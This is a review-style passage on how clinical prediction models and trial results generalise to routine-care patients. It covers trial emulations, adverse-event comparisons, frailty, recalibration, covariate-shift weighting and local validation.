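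Orcutt, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients*, emulated 11 influential trials of treatments for advanced lung, breast, prostate and bowel cancer, using records of 153,402 patients at about 280 American cancer clinics. For each cancer, they built a model that predicted risk of death from the time of the advanced diagnosis. The models had C-statistics between 0.75 and 0.81, and important predictors included age, weight loss, ability to function in daily life, and blood markers of frailty. They then sorted the patients in each emulated trial into thirds by predicted risk and compared the treatments within each third.

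The table gives median survival in months for four of the trials, with the new treatment first and the comparison treatment second.

| Trial | Published result | Low-risk third | Middle third | High-risk third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEYNOTE-189, lung | 22.0 and 10.6 | 23.9 and 19.8 | 12.4 and 11.0 | 5.1 and 4.7 |
| CLEOPATRA, breast | 57.1 and 40.8 | 90.6 and 51.9 | 53.1 and 42.2 | 21.6 and 17.5 |
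| CHAARTED, prostate | 57.6 and 44.0 | 65.5 and 67.8 | 53.0 and 40.7 | 33.4 and 21.7 |
| FIRE-3, bowel | 33.1 and 25.6 | 53.0 and 45.7 | 31.4 and 27.4 | 12.9 and 12.8 |

Across the 11 trials, median survival on the new treatment (or, in four trials, median time until the cancer progressed) was on average 62% shorter in the high-risk third of patients than in the published trial. The gain from treatment was typically smaller than the published gain by 2.3 months in the low-risk third, 4.2 months in the middle third and 5.7 months in the high-risk third.

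The written entry rules explain little of this. About 60% of the high-risk patients met all the rules, and when Orcutt and colleagues repeated the analysis on eligible patients only, the gain in median survival changed by less than three months in 31 of 33 comparisons. That is a loose standard, since many of the gains were under three months. Still, the result suggests that much of the selection happens when doctors decide which eligible patients to invite, so relaxing the written rules may not be enough to make trial participants typical.

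Some of the gap between the emulations and the real trials may come from the method. Even among patients who met the full entry rules, the emulated treatment effects were on average 35% weaker than the published ones, and only five of the 11 fell within the published confidence intervals. One possible reason is that the comparison patients could receive the new drug later, which would shrink the difference between the groups. The score for daily functioning was also missing from more than half of the records. The differences in survival between the thirds are more convincing, because they are large and do not depend on which treatment the patients received.

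An emulation can be checked if the original trial's data are available. *The R.O.A.D. to clinical trial emulation* describes a method that used routine records to derive rules for identifying which patients benefited from chemotherapy after surgery. The researchers then gave these rules to the team that had run the real trial, and the same subgroups benefited there by almost identical amounts. Orcutt and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and on patients held out from the same database, but not against the trials' individual patient records.

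### Hospital admissions and deaths

Another comparison uses serious adverse events, which almost every drug trial has to record. These are events that kill a participant, threaten life, lead to or prolong a hospital stay, or cause lasting disability or a birth defect. Researchers must report them whether or not the drug caused them. *Observed and expected serious adverse event rates in randomised clinical trials* explains that their rate in a perfectly representative trial should therefore be close to the rate of hospital admissions and deaths among ordinary patients.

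Hanlon, Butterly and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing trial representativeness using serious adverse events*, compared trial participants with ordinary patients across 483 drug trials, which covered 636,267 participants and 21 conditions. For each condition, they used the records of 2.3 million people in Wales to estimate how often patients of a given age and sex died or were urgently admitted to hospital. They then calculated how many of these events each trial would have had if its participants had been ordinary patients of the same age and sex, and divided the trial's actual number of serious adverse events by that expected number.

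| Condition | Actual events divided by expected events | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dementia | 0.27 | 0.17 to 0.44 |
| Parkinson's disease | 0.44 | 0.34 to 0.55 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.46 | 0.43 to 0.50 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.64 |
| Inflammatory bowel disease | 0.87 | 0.58 to 1.29 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 1.13 | 0.39 to 3.07 |
| Clots in the veins or lungs | 1.85 | 0.51 to 5.80 |

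The ratio was below 1 for 18 of the 21 conditions, and for 12 of those the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A model built on typical diabetes trials might predict an average risk of 5% of being admitted or dying within six months for people of a certain age and sex. With a ratio of 0.46, the average risk among ordinary patients of the same age and sex would be about 11%.

Adding a count of other illnesses to such a model would not fix the problem. Hanlon and colleagues also matched on the number of illnesses, using individual records from 125 trials, and the ratios moved closer to 1 but mostly stayed below it. They had to infer the illnesses from participants' medicines, so a better measure might have explained more of the gap.

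Trial participants may also have had fewer events because they received better care, or because companies failed to report some. Health services also differ between Wales and the trial countries. But the diabetes trials with ratios near 1 were often those that recruited people with kidney disease or a high risk of heart disease, as one would expect if the choice of participants explains much of the gap. The ratios may be slightly too high, because the trials counted some events that the Welsh figures did not.

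Frailty, a loss of physical reserve that makes people vulnerable to illness, is one likely missing factor. Wightman, Butterly and colleagues (2025), in *Frailty in randomized controlled trials of glucose-lowering therapies for type 2 diabetes*, measured it in 25,208 participants of 34 trials. Their frailty index is the share of 42 to 51 possible health problems that a person has. In the typical trial, 9.5% of participants scored above 0.2, a common threshold for frailty. That is close to the 10% to 25% of people with type 2 diabetes who are frail. But severe frailty was almost absent, with fewer than 1% of participants scoring above 0.4 in 32 of the 34 trials.

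The rate of serious adverse events doubled with each 0.1 increase in the frailty index (a rate ratio of 2.09), after adjustment for age and sex. A person with an index of 0.3 would therefore have more than four times as many serious events as someone of the same age and sex with an index of 0.1. A model without a measure of frailty could predict the same risk for both. Most trials lack the data to include such a measure. Of the 103 trials whose individual records Wightman and colleagues obtained, 66 had collected nothing on participants' ability to function in daily life.

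### Models built on trial data and tested in routine care

Besides their quality, trial data have another advantage for building models. Pajouheshnia and colleagues note that random allocation helps answer a question doctors often ask, what will happen to a patient without treatment. Routine records include few untreated patients at high risk, because doctors have usually treated them, whereas a trial's control group shows what happens without treatment.

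Trial data have disadvantages beyond the choice of participants. Trials often take place in specialist centres, where staff may measure predictors more precisely than an ordinary clinic would. Close monitoring can improve participants' health, in which case a model built on them will underestimate risk elsewhere. In a group taking a placebo, a strong placebo effect can also lead the model to underestimate the risk of an outcome such as pain. Follow-up is often too short to predict outcomes ten years ahead.

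Pajouheshnia and colleagues advise researchers to check consent first, because they can't use the data without it, and then to check sample size, length of follow-up, and whether the trial recorded the important predictors and outcomes. If the participants do not represent the intended patients, the data may be unsuitable for building a model, but researchers may still use the data to test one if they report the limitation. This seems reasonable, because a test on unusual patients still gives a correct result for people like them, whereas a model built on unusual patients uses their baseline risk in every prediction.

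When researchers move a model from a trial to routine care, its C-statistic often does not fall much, because ordinary patients vary more than trial participants. The S2TOP-BLEED score predicts major bleeding in people taking drugs to prevent clots after a stroke or a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. Its developers used data from six trials with 43,112 participants, 1,530 of whom had a major bleed. *External Validation of Risk Scores for Major Bleeding in a Population-Based Cohort* reports a C-statistic of 0.63 in those trials and 0.69 in a population-based group of patients, and attributes the rise to the greater variety of patients in that group. The score's calibration was only modest.

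MR PREDICTS @24H ranked patients in routine care very well, but its predictions were miscalibrated. The model predicts how well patients will recover from a stroke, using information available one day after doctors have removed a clot from a brain artery. Its developers built it on 781 patients from seven trials and first tested it on patients in a Dutch registry of everyone who had the procedure. The C-statistic for living independently after 90 days was 0.92 in the trials and 0.91 in the registry, but the predicted chances were too low for registry patients, with a predicted 40% corresponding to an actual chance of about 55%. The survival predictions were slightly too high, with a predicted 85% corresponding to about 82%.

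*Validation and simplification of the MR PREDICTS @24H model for outcome prediction* (Li, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2026) then tested the model on 6,154 patients, 77% of them from the same registry and the rest from three newer trials. Their median age was 72, compared with 67 in the original trials, and they were about four times as likely to have been disabled before the stroke. The C-statistic was again 0.91, and this time the average predicted chance of living independently (42.4%) almost matched the share of patients who did (43.0%). But Li and colleagues used a separate constant that the developers had supplied for patients outside trials, so the match does not show that the formula fitted to trial participants was correct for the registry.

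The model probably ranks patients well everywhere because it includes stroke severity a day after treatment, which is a very strong predictor. The aneurysm model had equally strong predictors and the same weakness in calibration.

Heart failure models have had less success. *Prediction models and risk scores in different types of heart failure* reports that a model from the OPTIME-CHF trial, whose participants were mostly American, performed poorly in Chinese patients. These patients differed from the trial's participants in country as well as type, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of trial selection. The PREDICT-HF model comes from another trial, PARADIGM-HF. According to *Utility of PREDICT-HF score in high-risk Asian heart failure patients receiving sacubitril/valsartan*, patients in that trial had to have adequate kidney function and tolerate a trial period on a standard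 heart drug before researchers assigned them to a treatment. A doctor can't tell in advance which patients would have tolerated the trial period, so it is hard to know for whom the model's risk estimates are accurate.

### Relative effects and absolute risk

Defenders of narrow trials can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that a trial's main purpose is to estimate how much a treatment changes risk, not how high the risk is. If a drug prevents a fifth of heart attacks in every kind of patient, a trial in unusually healthy people will still estimate that fraction correctly.

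In this invented example, a drug prevents a fifth of heart attacks and doubles the risk of a serious bleed, both in trial participants and in frail patients.

| | Typical participant | Frail patient in routine care |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of a heart attack without the drug | 5% | 15% |
| Risk of a heart attack with the drug | 4% | 12% |
| Risk of a serious bleed without the drug | 0.5% | 3% |
| Risk of a serious bleed with the drug | 1% | 6% |
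| Heart attacks prevented per 1,000 people | 10 | 30 |
| Extra serious bleeds per 1,000 people | 5 | 30 |

The trial estimated both relative effects correctly, but a doctor who relied on its absolute results would think that the drug prevents twice as many events as it causes, when in frail patients it causes as many as it prevents. The solution is to apply the trial's relative effects to baseline risks from ordinary patients. *Personalising the decision for prolonged dual antiplatelet therapy* did this for heart attack survivors in the north of England, applying a trial's relative effects on heart attacks, strokes and bleeding to each group's predicted risks.

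A trial's estimate of the treatment effect can apply to patients in routine care if relative effects are the same in everyone, which researchers can partly check by pooling the individual records of many trials. That is not enough to justify using a prediction model built on the trial, because such a model has to get the absolute risk right.

Hanlon, Butterly and colleagues (2023) made the largest check on illness burden, in *Treatment effect modification due to comorbidity*. They used the records of 128,331 participants in 120 company-sponsored trials to test whether each drug's effect changed with the number of other illnesses a person had, each of the six most common illnesses, or markers such as kidney function. They found no evidence that it did for any condition. The estimate was precise for SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs. Each additional illness changed their effect on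 HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, by 0.004 percentage points, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.02. For steroids in asthma, the interval was so wide that the study could have missed a sizeable difference.

Frailty also made little difference. In the 34 diabetes trials, SGLT2 inhibitors lowered HbA1c by about 1.2 percentage points, and each increase of 0.1 in the frailty index reduced that benefit by only 0.08 points. The drugs' effects were similar in men and women too. In a pooled analysis cited in *A decade of progress in type 2 diabetes and cardiovascular disease*, SGLT2 inhibitors reduced the risk of the main heart outcomes by 23% in men and 25% in women.

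Age is a clearer exception. *Age and sex differences in efficacy of treatments for type 2 diabetes* (Hanlon, Butterly and colleagues, 2025) combined 601 trials of three classes of diabetes drug, with individual records for 103 of them. SGLT2 inhibitors lowered HbA1c less in older people, by 0.17 to 0.25 percentage points for every 30 years of age. Yet they reduced the rate of heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease more in older people, by 9% in women aged 65 and 16% in women aged 75. GLP-1 drugs reduced this rate less in older people. The reduction was 15% in women aged 55 and an estimated 9% in women aged 75, for whom the data were also compatible with no effect.

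The relative effect therefore changed with age, and a doctor who judged SGLT2 inhibitors by blood sugar alone would have drawn the wrong conclusion about older patients. Neither class showed a convincing difference between men and women. The age findings are less certain for heart events than for HbA1c, because only 23 trials reported heart events and the estimates for GLP-1 drugs changed when Hanlon and colleagues removed single trials.

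Cancer immunotherapy may be another exception. These drugs can take months to work, so patients likely to die soon may not live long enough to benefit. In the emulation of KEYNOTE-189, the drug added 0.4 months to median survival in the high-risk third, and in two other emulated immunotherapy trials high-risk patients did slightly worse with the drug. *Causal AI for cancer immunotherapy* describes a similar emulation in bladder cancer, where the advantage of immunotherapy became clearer when the researchers excluded the third of patients at highest risk. But when Orcutt and colleagues compared average survival over a fixed period instead of the median, the immunotherapy drugs added about 1.5 months in both the low-risk and the high-risk thirds, in the trials where the gain was significant. That is a large proportional gain for the high-risk patients, who typically live five months.

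Two smaller studies also found differences. In a trial of restoring blood flow to the heart in people with weakened hearts, *Impact of baseline risk of death or hospitalization on effectiveness of revascularization* found that a patient's predicted risk did not change the effect on the main outcome, but low-risk patients tended to benefit more on a narrower outcome. In a trial of exercise and other lifestyle changes for frail older people, *Multimorbidity patterns influence mobility disability prevention in frail older adults* found that the programme reduced the risk of losing mobility or dying by 20% in people with one combination of illnesses and by 24% in people with another. Analyses by age, sex and single diseases had shown no clear difference. If that result holds up, counting illnesses may hide differences that depend on which illnesses a person has.

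Apparent differences in effect between subgroups are often false alarms, because researchers who test many subgroups will find some differences by chance. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses*, examined the plans for 356 pooled analyses. Of the 336 that included tests for differing effects, only 12 stated the expected direction in advance. Of the 166 with published results, 32 reported the same subgroup analyses that had been planned.

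The evidence for constant relative effects comes from the trials themselves, so it covers only the kinds of people who joined them. In the 120 trials, relatively few participants had more than three other illnesses. The diabetes trials rarely enrolled anyone over 80, and those in which researchers could measure frailty had almost no severely frail participants. Assuming that the relative effect is the same in these groups is also an extrapolation, though probably a safer one than assuming that their baseline risk is the same.

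Routine records can extend the check to some of the people missing from trials. *Safety and effectiveness of SGLT2 inhibitors in a UK population* reports that, in British records, SGLT2 inhibitors lowered HbA1c by 0.4 percentage points more than the third class, DPP-4 inhibitors, in patients under 70. In patients aged 70 and over, they lowered it no more than DPP-4 inhibitors did. This agrees with the smaller effect on blood sugar that Hanlon and colleagues found in older trial participants.

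*Emulating real-world GLP-1 efficacy in type 2 diabetes through causal learning* simulated a diabetes trial called LEAD-5 for patients outside its entry range. A GLP-1 drug that had worked better than insulin in the trial worked worse than insulin for some of these patients in the simulation. The paper also reports that the simulation exaggerated the effects of individual drugs and found an effect on blood pressure that the real trial had not, so it is much weaker evidence than the British comparison.

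## Studies of adjusting a model to a new population

When a model predicts badly in new patients, researchers can change it until it predicts well. The smallest change that works is evidence of why the model predicted badly. If changing the constant is enough, the original weights still work and only the baseline risk differed. If a particular predictor needs a new weight, that predictor probably relates differently to the outcome in the new patients.

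### The updating methods

Moons and colleagues list the updating methods from the smallest change to the largest. The table groups them into four steps.

| Change to the model | Errors it can correct | Can the C-statistic change? | Likely problem if this change is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| New constant | Risks that are all too high or all too low | No | Different baseline risk |
| New constant, and one factor that multiplies every weight | Also risks that are too spread out or too close together | No | Overfitting, noisier measurements or generally weaker effects |
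| New weights for some or all predictors | Also poor ranking | Yes | Some predictors relate differently to the outcome |
| Added predictors | Also poor ranking | Yes | The model left out something important |

The first two changes have the same form, which *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* sets out:

new linear predictor = a + b × old linear predictor

Researchers estimate a and b by fitting a logistic regression to the new patients, with the old linear predictor as the only variable. To change only the constant a, they fix b at 1. Adding the same number to every patient's linear predictor, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the patients in the same order, so the C-statistic does not change. A negative b would reverse the order, which would mean that the model had ranked people backwards.

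*External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* lists the weights of a fertility model after each of three updates. The model estimates a couple's chance of having a baby over several cycles of in vitro fertilisation (IVF). These are some of its weights:

| | Original | New constant | Rescaled | Re-estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −0.995 | −0.983 | −1.193 | −1.775 |
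| Second cycle instead of first | −0.239 | −0.239 | −0.178 | −0.226 |
| Sperm injected into the egg, instead of standard IVF | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.161 | −0.006 |
| No previous pregnancy | −0.077 | −0.077 | −0.057 | −0.143 |
| Male infertility | −0.101 | −0.101 | −0.075 | 0.051 |

*External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* shows that the constant hardly changed when it alone was adjusted, so the average prediction was already about right. Rescaling multiplied every weight by about 0.75, so the original predictions were too extreme. In the original model, sperm injection raised the odds of a birth by 24%, but when the weights were re-estimated on the new patients, it made almost no difference. The weight for male infertility also changed sign, but both values are small, and re-estimated weights pick up chance patterns in the new sample.

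A successful adjustment narrows down the reasons a model may have failed but does not identify a single one, since overfitting, noisier measurements and weaker effects all call for the same rescaling. The number of new patients also matters, because a small sample may be enough to estimate a new constant but not to show that one predictor's weight is wrong. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a systematic review, concludes that simple updates are often sufficient when the two populations differ little, and that larger differences may require new weights. It found no guidance on updating more complex models such as deep neural networks.

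### A diabetes model with a new baseline

Moons and colleagues describe a model that predicts heart attacks, strokes and similar events in people with type 2 diabetes. Its developers built it on data from the ADVANCE trial and tested it on 1,836 participants in another diabetes trial, DIABHYCAR, 183 of whom had an event within four years. The C-statistic was 0.685. The ratio of predicted to observed risk was 0.82, so the model predicted roughly 150 events when 183 occurred.

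The researchers suspected that the two trials differed in the participants' average characteristics and treatments. They replaced the model's baseline risk and the average value of each predictor with the DIABHYCAR figures but kept all the weights. The ratio rose to 1.13, or about 207 predicted events, with a confidence interval (0.98 to 1.31) that includes 1. Moons and colleagues consider the calibration good, although the model now overestimated risk for the tenth of patients at highest risk.

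The method may explain why the correction overshot. If the baseline comes from the whole group's event rate, the model assigns that rate to a patient with average characteristics. But a group's average risk is usually higher than the risk of its average member. For example, if a patient with average characteristics has a 10% risk, but half the group have a 5% risk and the other half have a 20% risk, the group's average risk is 12.5%.

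This kind of correction is practical because it requires only the new population's event rate and average characteristics, not individual records. It also worked when the ADVANCE researchers tested two older heart disease models on their own participants. One model was developed in people with diabetes and the other, a Framingham equation, in the general public. Both overestimated risk, and a new baseline greatly improved their calibration. The Framingham test was a domain validation, so the error can be mostly in the baseline even when the kind of patient changes greatly.

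Giving a model a new baseline does not always correct its predictions in a new population. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* (Elayan, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) cites a Western model of who will develop the disease, which overestimated the risk of older Chinese adults. After recalibration, the model still overestimated the five-year risk in both sexes.

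### Decisions before and after an update

The Tufts team used trial participants to test how much each update improves decisions. Gulati and colleagues examined 132 pairs of a model and a trial, and counted a model as potentially harmful if its net benefit was lower than that of treating everyone or treating no one. They used thresholds from half the trial's outcome rate to twice that rate.

| | Original model | New constant | New constant and rescaled weights | Re-estimated weights |
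|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful at half the outcome rate | 55% | 49% | 19% | 17% |
| Harmful at the outcome rate | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful at twice the outcome rate | 44% | 40% | 20% | 22% |
| Harmful anywhere in the range | 91% | 73% | 53% | 48% |

A new constant removed all the harm at a threshold equal to the average risk, where a model has the least to beat. If p is the outcome rate and the threshold is also p, the net benefit of treating everyone is

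p − (1 − p) × p/(1 − p) = 0

Treating no one also has a net benefit of 0. The model's net benefit is p times the difference between the share of people with the outcome whom it flags and the share of people without the outcome whom it flags. The model therefore beats both policies if it flags people with the outcome more often than people without it, which even a weak model can do.

Treatment decisions are harder to get right at thresholds far from the average risk, because they depend on accurate predictions for patients whose risk is unusually low or high. Suppose the average risk is 10% and a new constant has corrected the model's predictions of 10%, but the calibration slope is still 0.6. A patient with a predicted risk of 4% then has an actual risk of about 6%, and would wrongly go untreated at a 5% threshold. A patient with a predicted risk of 22% has an actual risk of about 16%, and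 would wrongly be treated at a 20% threshold. Rescaling the weights corrects both errors, and it removed more than half of the remaining harm at each of the two outer thresholds.

Re-estimating every weight added little, and 48% of the models were still harmful at some decision threshold in the range. Wrong weights are unlikely to explain this, because Gulati and colleagues had fitted the weights to the same patients. The predictors probably contain too little information to identify patients whose risk is far from average, especially in trials whose participants resemble one another. Gulati and colleagues advise using ordinary models mainly for decisions with a threshold close to the average risk, particularly where nobody can update the model.

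They also say the 91% may be too pessimistic, because a model counts as harmful if it does badly at a single threshold, even one that no doctor would use. The results after updating are probably too optimistic, because the team updated and evaluated each model on the same patients.

### Testing the updated model

Every updated model is partly new and needs another test, as Moons and colleagues recommend. *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* treats adding predictors as equivalent to building a new model, which would need another external validation, so the study changed only the constant and the weights. But the accuracy of even a new constant depends on the sample used to estimate it.

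Elayan, Broomfield and colleagues rebuilt a published model of death within five years of COPD diagnosis, using 55,593 English patients diagnosed between 2004 and 2012, and tested it on 10,907 patients diagnosed in the next two years. The C-statistic was 0.79 and the calibration slope 0.99, but the model predicted that 24% would die and only 21% did. A version built without London patients predicted that 25% of them would die, and 19% did. Since the ranking and slope were good, the error was almost entirely in the baseline, and a new constant removed it.

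The researchers went back to the original records to see whether they could have prevented the error. They took a model built on patients diagnosed before 2010, adjusted it using those diagnosed from 2010 to 2012, and tested it on those diagnosed after 2012. The error fell from 3 percentage points to just under 1.

The study also shows that discarding the old model can make predictions worse when there are few new patients. A model built only on the 235 new patients from the North East of England had a C-statistic of 0.73 and a calibration slope of 0.29, even after a correction for overfitting. The model built on older records from the rest of England had a C-statistic of 0.79 and a slope of 1.01 in the same patients, without any adjustment.

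### Weighting the old sample

Researchers can refit a model after giving more weight to the people in the development sample who resemble the new population. Suppose that 10 of the 100 people in the development sample are over 80, but 55% of the new population are. Each person over 80 gets a weight of 55/10 = 5.5, and everyone else gets a weight of 45/90 = 0.5. The weighted sample then has the same share of people over 80 as the new population.

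When there are many characteristics, the weights come from a model that estimates the probability that a person belongs to the new population. In *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021) convert these probabilities into odds and refit the prediction model with the odds as weights. This requires the new patients' characteristics but not their outcomes. The same weights can also be used to estimate how large the model's errors will be in the new population.

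Weighting helps when the model has the wrong form. If the form is right, the unweighted fit is already correct for everyone and is more precise than the weighted one. In a simulation by Steingrimsson and colleagues, the outcome follows the curve 1 + X + 0.5X². The best-fitting straight line rises by about 3 per unit of X among people with values near 2, and by about 9 among people with values near 8. A straight-line model fitted mostly to the first group will be badly wrong for the second, and weighting shifts the line towards the people the model will be used for.

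The cost is precision, because a few people now count for a lot. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would provide the same amount of information:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

In the example, this is 100² / (10 × 5.5² + 90 × 0.5²) = 10,000 / 325, or about 31. The sample of 100 is now only as informative as a sample of 31, so the margins of error are about 1.8 times as wide. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) links a small effective sample size to poor accuracy in the new population and recommends dropping unnecessary characteristics before calculating the weights.

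A partial correction reduces the effective sample size less than a full one. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) discusses raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, the weights in the example become 2.35 and 0.71. People over 80 then make up 27% of the weighted sample instead of 55%, but the effective sample size is about 76. The best power depends on things researchers usually don't know, such as how wrong the model's form is.

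Weighting cannot help if the old sample has nobody over 80, because there are no records in that age group to weight. It needs the same two conditions as applying a trial's results to other patients: every kind of new patient could have appeared in the old data, and the predictors relate to the outcome in the same way in both populations. A trial that excluded frail patients fails the first condition, and one that admitted only the healthiest frail patients may fail the second.

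Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models*, tested weighting on 166,394 Swedish heart attack patients, 351 of whom had a cardiac arrest within 90 days of leaving hospital. They let no old patient count for more than one new patient. When the old and new groups overlapped and there were few new patients, the weighted model had a calibration slope of 0.98, better than the alternatives. With enough new patients, a model built on them alone did slightly better (0.95 against 0.92). When the groups did not overlap, weighting made no difference.

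A larger comparison, *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues, 2026), simulated each of 2,592 combinations of populations and sample sizes 200 times. The table shows the results when the old and new populations differed in case mix, baseline risk and the effect of a predictor, and three quarters of the patients came from the old population.

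| Method | Median calibration slope | Range of 95% of the slopes |
|---|---|---|
| New model built on the new patients only | 0.73 | 0.54 to 0.95 |
| Old model with a new constant | 0.75 | 0.66 to 0.83 |
| Old model with a new constant and rescaled weights | 1.00 | 0.74 to 1.29 |
| Weighted model built on both groups | 0.81 | 0.69 to 0.93 |

As expected, a new constant could not correct the slope. Rescaling was right on average but unreliable in any one sample. The simulation paper recommends weighting, because researchers seldom know how two populations differ and weighting gave fairly steady results in most situations. However, weighting's typical slope of 0.81 is still too low, and when the populations barely overlapped, the method gave every patient in the old data a weight of 0. The old data helped most when new patients were scarce. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability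 and transportability* reports that developers of clinical models have rarely used weighting.

### Varied training data and choosing among models

Developers can also try to build models that need less adjustment. De Jong, Moons and colleagues propose choosing predictors by how consistently they work across studies, in *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies*. Their procedure adds predictors one at a time and uses internal-external cross-validation to judge each addition, rewarding high average accuracy and penalising variation between studies. They applied it to 20 cohorts with 10,873 people to predict an irregular heartbeat, and to 11 studies with 10,014 people to update a thrombosis model. Improving consistency sometimes lowered average accuracy.

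A doctor with several published models can instead choose the one built on patients whose outcomes were most like those of the doctor's own patients. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* tested this on people whose bowel cancer had spread to the liver. Among patients treated with surgery alone, the share alive without a recurrence after five years ranged from 22% at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore to 62% in Graz, Austria. A model built at Johns Hopkins had an average calibration error below 10 percentage points in Rotterdam and Yokohama, where recurrence was about as common, but nearly 35 points in Graz. For each of the five surgery-only groups, the model from the group with the most similar recurrence rate had the lowest or second-lowest error.

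The Graz model was well calibrated in Cleveland, another low-risk group, but using it there was hardly better than treating all the patients, because it gave nearly everyone a risk between 20% and 45%. The selection rule also requires the local recurrence rate, and a doctor who knows that rate and the patients' average characteristics could often correct a model's baseline instead. The study did not compare these two options, but it suggests choosing a model by similarity where recalibration is not feasible.

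### Replacing external validation with repeated local tests

If most models need local adjustment, testing them elsewhere may seem of little use. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *All models are local*, propose replacing external validation with recurring local validation. Each hospital would test a model on its own past records before adopting it, then run it on current patients without using its predictions in their care, and adjust it based on the results. The hospital would then keep testing the model for as long as it was in use. Software companies already monitor their machine learning systems this way.

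Like Futoma and colleagues, they are mainly concerned with models that rely on local practice. They write that if a model of hospital readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible. They also point to Epic's decision to tune its second sepsis model to each hospital. The shorter published version, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), adds that only local tests can show how staff respond to a model's output, and therefore whether the model is useful at that site.

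Small hospitals have little data for adjusting a model. Youssef and colleagues argue that even a little local data can be valuable, and cite a model of patients' deterioration that researchers adapted to covid-19 with data from the first few weeks of the pandemic. The COPD results only partly support this. With 235 patients, adjusting the old model did no harm, but building a new one failed. A small hospital therefore still depends on a model that works reasonably well elsewhere, which only tests elsewhere can identify.

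Local tests also become harder to interpret once staff act on the predictions, as with the sepsis alerts and the delirium model. Si and colleagues acknowledge that validation after deployment has its own problems, but they consider external validation essential for any tool meant for use beyond its original setting and want researchers to repeat it as patients and care change.

Another objection is that one hospital's records, like a single trial, may include too few people over 85 for researchers to detect that the model's predictions for them are wrong. Pooling such patients from many hospitals would give a clearer answer, but that is a form of external validation.

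*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* takes a middle position, which seems the most reasonable. It recommends testing a model meant for one institution on later patients there, then running a silent trial. Validation at other institutions becomes particularly important if the model is meant for wider use.

A model can be tested repeatedly without being rebuilt each time. The 2026 simulation paper by Elayan and colleagues cites a study of a model that predicts kidney injury after a heart procedure. Over six years, the researchers completely refit one version every year on the previous year's patients. They monitored the accuracy of another version and changed it only when a test showed a need, which led to one refit and two recalibrations. The monitored version was better calibrated than the one refit every year.
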